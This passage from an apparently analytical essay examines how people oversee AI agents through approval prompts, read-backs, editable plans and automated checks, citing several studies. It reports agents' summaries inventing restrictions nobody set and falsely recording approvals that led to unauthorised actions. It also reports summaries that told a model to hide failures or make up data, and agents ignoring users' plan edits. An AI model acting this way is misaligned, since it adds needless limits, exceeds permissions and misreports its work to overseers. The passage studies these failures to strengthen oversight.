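Fewer prompts may not make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, people asked about all 18 actions allowed 40% of the overreach. Those asked only about the ten actions that an automated reviewer referred to them allowed 46%, although seven of the ten were overreach. Another group wrote their own rules in advance, chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Cutting the number of prompts to three might still help, and the last group saw a different selection of actions. But these results are a reason to improve the question as well as to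 ask it less often.

Undo can replace some approval questions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them all at the end. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still held for the user to review. The file system doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, and it would not protect a database on another server.

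### Pasted answers and answers written by AI

Approvers may not write the explanations themselves. The developer could paste in the agent's own description, or ask a chatbot for two sentences that will satisfy the grader. The explanation could be accurate even if she hasn't read it. One AI model would then be grading another's output, so the process would be a slower form of automated review.

Software can make pasting awkward. *Do Not Copy/Paste* (2026) describes a small pilot that used special characters to hinder direct copying of AI-written code. Participants reported that they copied less, edited more and understood the code better, but these are self-reports. A determined person can also retype a chatbot's answer or use software that removes the characters.

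Asking approvers for a shorter answer may work better than trying to stop them from pasting one. Few people would open a chatbot to answer "test or live?", because typing the answer is quicker. If approvers predict the action before the agent proposes anything, they also have nothing to paste from the agent, although a chatbot that has seen the task could still guess. A company could also plant an occasional false proposal to see whether approvers who explain an action correctly also make the correct decision. Villamarín Salomón suggested a similar test with harmless emails.

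### An experiment that could settle it

A useful trial would randomly assign working developers to click, retype, choose, explain or predict after seeing the same description of what the command will do. A sixth group would see the description and then wait as long as the others take to answer. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) used such a control in a study of AI-assisted writing, where people had to engage with the task to unlock the AI's features. Comparison with that group suggested that the delay alone did not explain the changes in how people worked.

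Each developer would work through at least 100 ordinary prompts, with one dangerous proposal planted among them. As in Anthropic's study, approving it would not run anything. The researchers would randomly place it early or late to test whether each method becomes less effective with repetition, without confusing the effect of habit with differences in individual speed. Some of the planted proposals should be ones that an automated reviewer allows, since a person would need to catch those.

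The main results would be the share of dangerous proposals that people refuse and the share of legitimate ones they refuse by mistake. Both are needed because a method that makes people reject everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. The researchers should also record how long people take, whether they paste their answers, and whether they can say why they refused.

An experiment would need about 140 people per group who see the proposal late in a session to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in late refusals from 5% to 15%. Six groups would need 840 people, fewer than Anthropic's 1,053 testers, but the early proposals and the comparisons between several methods would require more. A single session would not show what happens after a year. To find out, a company would have to keep different groups of its own developers on different prompts and plant a false proposal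 every few weeks.

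## AI agents that state their understanding before acting

An AI agent can also do the restating. Before it starts work, it tells the person who gave the instruction what it is going to do, so that they can correct it. As in aviation, the person gives the instruction, the agent reads it back, and the person checks the read-back (the "hearback"). The person already knows what they meant, whereas an approver who restates an agent's action has to work out what the agent means.

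Requests to agents are less specific than clearances, though. A controller gives a pilot a few standard items, and the pilot can repeat them all. Someone who asks an agent for a report leaves out most of the details, and the agent fills them in. Repeating the request therefore confirms very little, and the person needs to hear which details the agent added.

### First-quarter sales

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building the wrong table because it assumed calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters. Suppose a manager whose company's financial year begins in October asks for "a table of first-quarter sales". She wants October to December.

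Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a table of first-quarter sales. If the agent answers, "I'll make a table of first-quarter sales", she will agree, because those are her own words. Suppose it answers instead, "I'll add up sales from January 1 to March 31, using the orders database and leaving out returns." She sees that the dates are wrong and says that the quarter starts in October. She may also decide that she wants returns included, which she had not thought about before. The agent repeats her changes, she confirms them, and it begins.

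The agent could have asked a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean the calendar quarter or the fiscal quarter?" A question like this is quicker to answer, but the agent will ask it only if it notices both possibilities. A restatement that includes dates exposes the mistake even when the agent has not noticed the ambiguity. Pilots who misheard a controller often didn't read back what they had heard because they felt too sure of it.

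Vague wording can give an agent a reason to ask what the user means. *ClarEval* (2026) tests coding agents by making clear requests vague, for example by asking them to "organize" a list instead of "sort" it. The agent then has to find out whether the user wants the list sorted.

Agents can also show a plan for approval, which lets the person object to the method as well as the goal. In an example from *Magentic-UI*, a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's website officially sells the charger. The request is clear, so the agent has no reason to ask a question, but the user can correct the plan after seeing it.

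### Whether agents ask, and whether it helps

Agents do much better when they get the missing information. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks built from real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The opening request for each task left out important requirements. The agent could question a client, played by another AI model, and then had to write the software alone. The table shows how many tasks two inexpensive models completed with every test passed.

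| What the agent could find out | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6% | 5% |
| Questions at any time during the work | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Part of the gain probably comes from how the tests work. They run the software with particular inputs and check for particular outputs, and an agent that cannot ask may have no way to learn the required format. The simulated client also knew every answer and always replied, whereas a real client might not know what she wants until she sees it.

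Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could keep asking questions as they worked. Li and colleagues suggest that getting new answers halfway through made the agents confuse old assumptions with current requirements. That is a reason to do the read-back before the work starts. Even then, agents stopped asking too early, having learned on average only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements in full, depending on the model.

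Gulati and colleagues measured timing more directly by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in a task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. Learning the goal after 70% of the work no longer helped. On a second set of tasks there was no reliable effect, and on a third, which involved repairing code, even late information helped.

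When the models in that study could decide whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the work. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on shortened descriptions of software bugs. Those models rarely asked questions unless instructed to, but when they had to ask, they solved up to 74% more of the problems. Both studies tested older models.

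Newer agents still miss many gaps in their instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) over 20,160 runs. In some runs, they left out the task's restrictions, such as a ban on reading secret material. The agents rarely asked about what was missing. They finished 77.5% of those tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but kept within the missing restrictions only 4.7% of the time.

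This is a harsh test, because nobody had told the agents about the restrictions. But people leave restrictions out too, often because they seem obvious. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. An agent can't ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists. But if it says it will read the staff profiles to find out who is free, the user can tell it not to.

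Agents may be able to ask better questions without a better model. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that searches widely for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, the method identified the necessary questions better than methods that leave the decision to the model.

### Why people reject more plans than actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible because plans come at a natural break and describe the work in ordinary language, while permission prompts interrupt the work to show a command.

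The figures would also fit people who read plans and single actions equally carefully, or equally carelessly. A plan contains several steps, and one bad step is enough to reject it. If people rejected each step independently at the 3% rate for single actions, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans. Real plans may be shorter, but the two percentages are still not directly comparable.

Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, because the agent writes them when it knows least about the task. Developers will reject some sound plans too, perhaps because they prefer a different library or because seeing the plan changed their minds. They are less likely to have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

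Researchers could test how closely people read by planting a serious mistake in a plan and counting how many users reject it, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command in its study of paid testers. They would also need to record the reason for each rejection, since someone could reject the plan over its wording without noticing the mistake.

### Editing a plan before the agent starts

*Magentic-UI* lets users change the agent's plan, not only accept or reject it. The system first asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists its plan as steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and the agent revises the plan until the user presses or types "Accept".

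Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. They supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences. Several said the agent followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not followed their edits. An editable plan can therefore give people a false sense of control if the agent ignores their edits.

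Some participants wanted the agent to ask more questions. One said an agent recommending restaurants should first ask about budget and diet. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that one user did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Stating that assumption in the plan would have let the user correct it before the agent looked up any prices.

A larger test used a simulated user, an AI model that had a human-written plan for solving each of 162 general research questions. The system answered 30.3% of the questions correctly by itself and 51.9% with the simulated user's help. But the simulated user could also help when the system got stuck, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. The test shows that a knowledgeable helper is useful, but not how much of the gain came from discussing the plan.

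### Explaining a rule correctly and breaking it

In the freelance tasks, Li and colleagues started two separate runs from the end of each conversation with the client. The agent wrote the software in one run and answered questions about the requirements in the other. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents explained it wrongly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time, depending on the model. A client who heard those explanations in a read-back could have corrected them.

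A wrong explanation was also a useful warning, since the software failed the tests for 32% to 66% of the requirements that the agent had explained wrongly. But the software still failed for about 9% to 14% of those the agent had explained correctly. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that badly formed data should cause an error and that a valid but empty history should produce an empty result. But its program converted all input into a list before checking it, which turned one kind of badly formed data into a valid empty list. The program then returned an empty result instead of an error.

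A hearback would not have caught that mistake, because the explanation was right. The mistake resembles that of the pilot who read back a radio frequency correctly and dialled in another. The comparison with a read-back isn't exact, since the agent that wrote the program had not seen the explanation. Writing the explanation first might have reminded the agent to follow it, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

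### Summaries with rules that nobody set

A restatement can also introduce an error. When agents on long tasks run out of room for the history of their work, they write a summary, discard most of the history and continue from the summary. This is a kind of read-back without a hearback, because often only the agent reads the summary.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared such summaries with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. For two small models, 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries included restrictions that nobody had set, and 0.1% and 1.3% listed an action as approved when it was not. One agent planned to request approval to publish a draft on an internal wiki, although it was free to publish there. In another case, someone had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still listed the change as approved.

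To test whether the false sentences affected the agents' actions, Chu restarted the agents from the same point with those sentences replaced by harmless filler. When the false sentences claimed approval, replacing them reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to seven in 120 runs. But Chu combined those runs only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

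The result for invented restrictions was weaker still. In the main planned test, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs without the filler and 119 of 148 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of these agents didn't know the correct target for the action, so they still had something to ask about after the false restriction was gone.

A clearer instruction prevented most of the invented restrictions. The agents' original instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence that limited this requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

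These were small models on artificial tasks, and other AI models judged the summaries. But the problem also occurs in larger systems. Chu cites a report in which OpenAI found instructions to hide failures or make up missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries during training and 0.27% of another's.

### Making a read-back worth reading

A person can skim an agent's read-back and miss an error, just as a busy controller can miss a pilot's mistake. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using an AI agent for everyday tasks, some participants did not notice that the agent's itinerary conflicted with what they had asked for, perhaps because the plan looked plausible. One *Magentic-UI* participant admitted to being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them.

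Echoing the request makes skimming more likely, because the person reads their own words back and finds nothing wrong. The agent would do better to list only what it has added to the request. In the sales example, that might be "January to March, orders database, returns left out". The most important item should come first, in case the person reads only one.

An agent may not realise that it has made an assumption, though. If it assumes that "quarter" means a calendar quarter, it won't list that as a choice. A safer rule, as on a pilot's checklist, is to make the agent state the actual values of certain items, such as dates, recipients, server names and the number of records it will change, whether or not it has doubts.

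Giving reasons for a plan might also help. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged plans more accurately when an AI model explained them, although the explanations had little effect on how much people trusted the planner. But reasons make a read-back longer, and some *Magentic-UI* participants already found the plans wordy.

### Comparing the work with the plan

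Once the person has agreed to a plan, software can compare the agent's work with it, much as air traffic control over the North Atlantic compares the route loaded in an aircraft with the one the controller assigned. For the sales table, the software could check that the earliest sale was in October and the latest in December. For the program that accepted invalid data, the agent could turn its own correct explanation into a test by feeding the program invalid data and checking whether it reported an error.

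If an action can't be undone, the software has to compare it with what was approved before the agent acts. For example, if a manager has agreed to an email to 12 customers, the software should count the recipients before sending it. This check can stop the agent from emailing 12,000 people by mistake, but not from emailing the wrong 12 if the manager approved them.

The software also needs a record of the agreement that the agent can't rewrite. Adding a correct list of permissions to a faulty summary is not enough. When Chu planted a false approval in the summary, agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. They still took it in 42 runs when Chu added the correct permissions below the false approval, but in only one when Chu replaced the false approval with filler.

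### Agents that check other agents

Agents increasingly pass work to each other, and they can pass on mistakes with it. In a small exploratory test, Chu gave one model's summaries to a different model. The second model also acted on doubtful restrictions, and it asked for confirmation less often once the restrictions were gone, so switching models did not provide an independent check.

Li and colleagues had a supervising agent compare each of the simulated client's replies with the full requirements before the coding agent saw it. The supervising agent sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. The revision corrected a wrong reply in 46% of those cases and made a correct one wrong in 3%. In most of the rest, the reply was correct both before and after revision.

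The supervisor could catch these errors because it had the complete requirements, much as a controller has the original clearance. An agent that saw only the reply could have checked whether it made sense, but not whether it was correct. Neither study tested a full read-back between agents, in which the agent receiving a task restates it and the agent that assigned it confirms or corrects the restatement. Researchers could easily try this on the freelance tasks by having the coding agent, before writing any code, send the client a list of everything it had understood.
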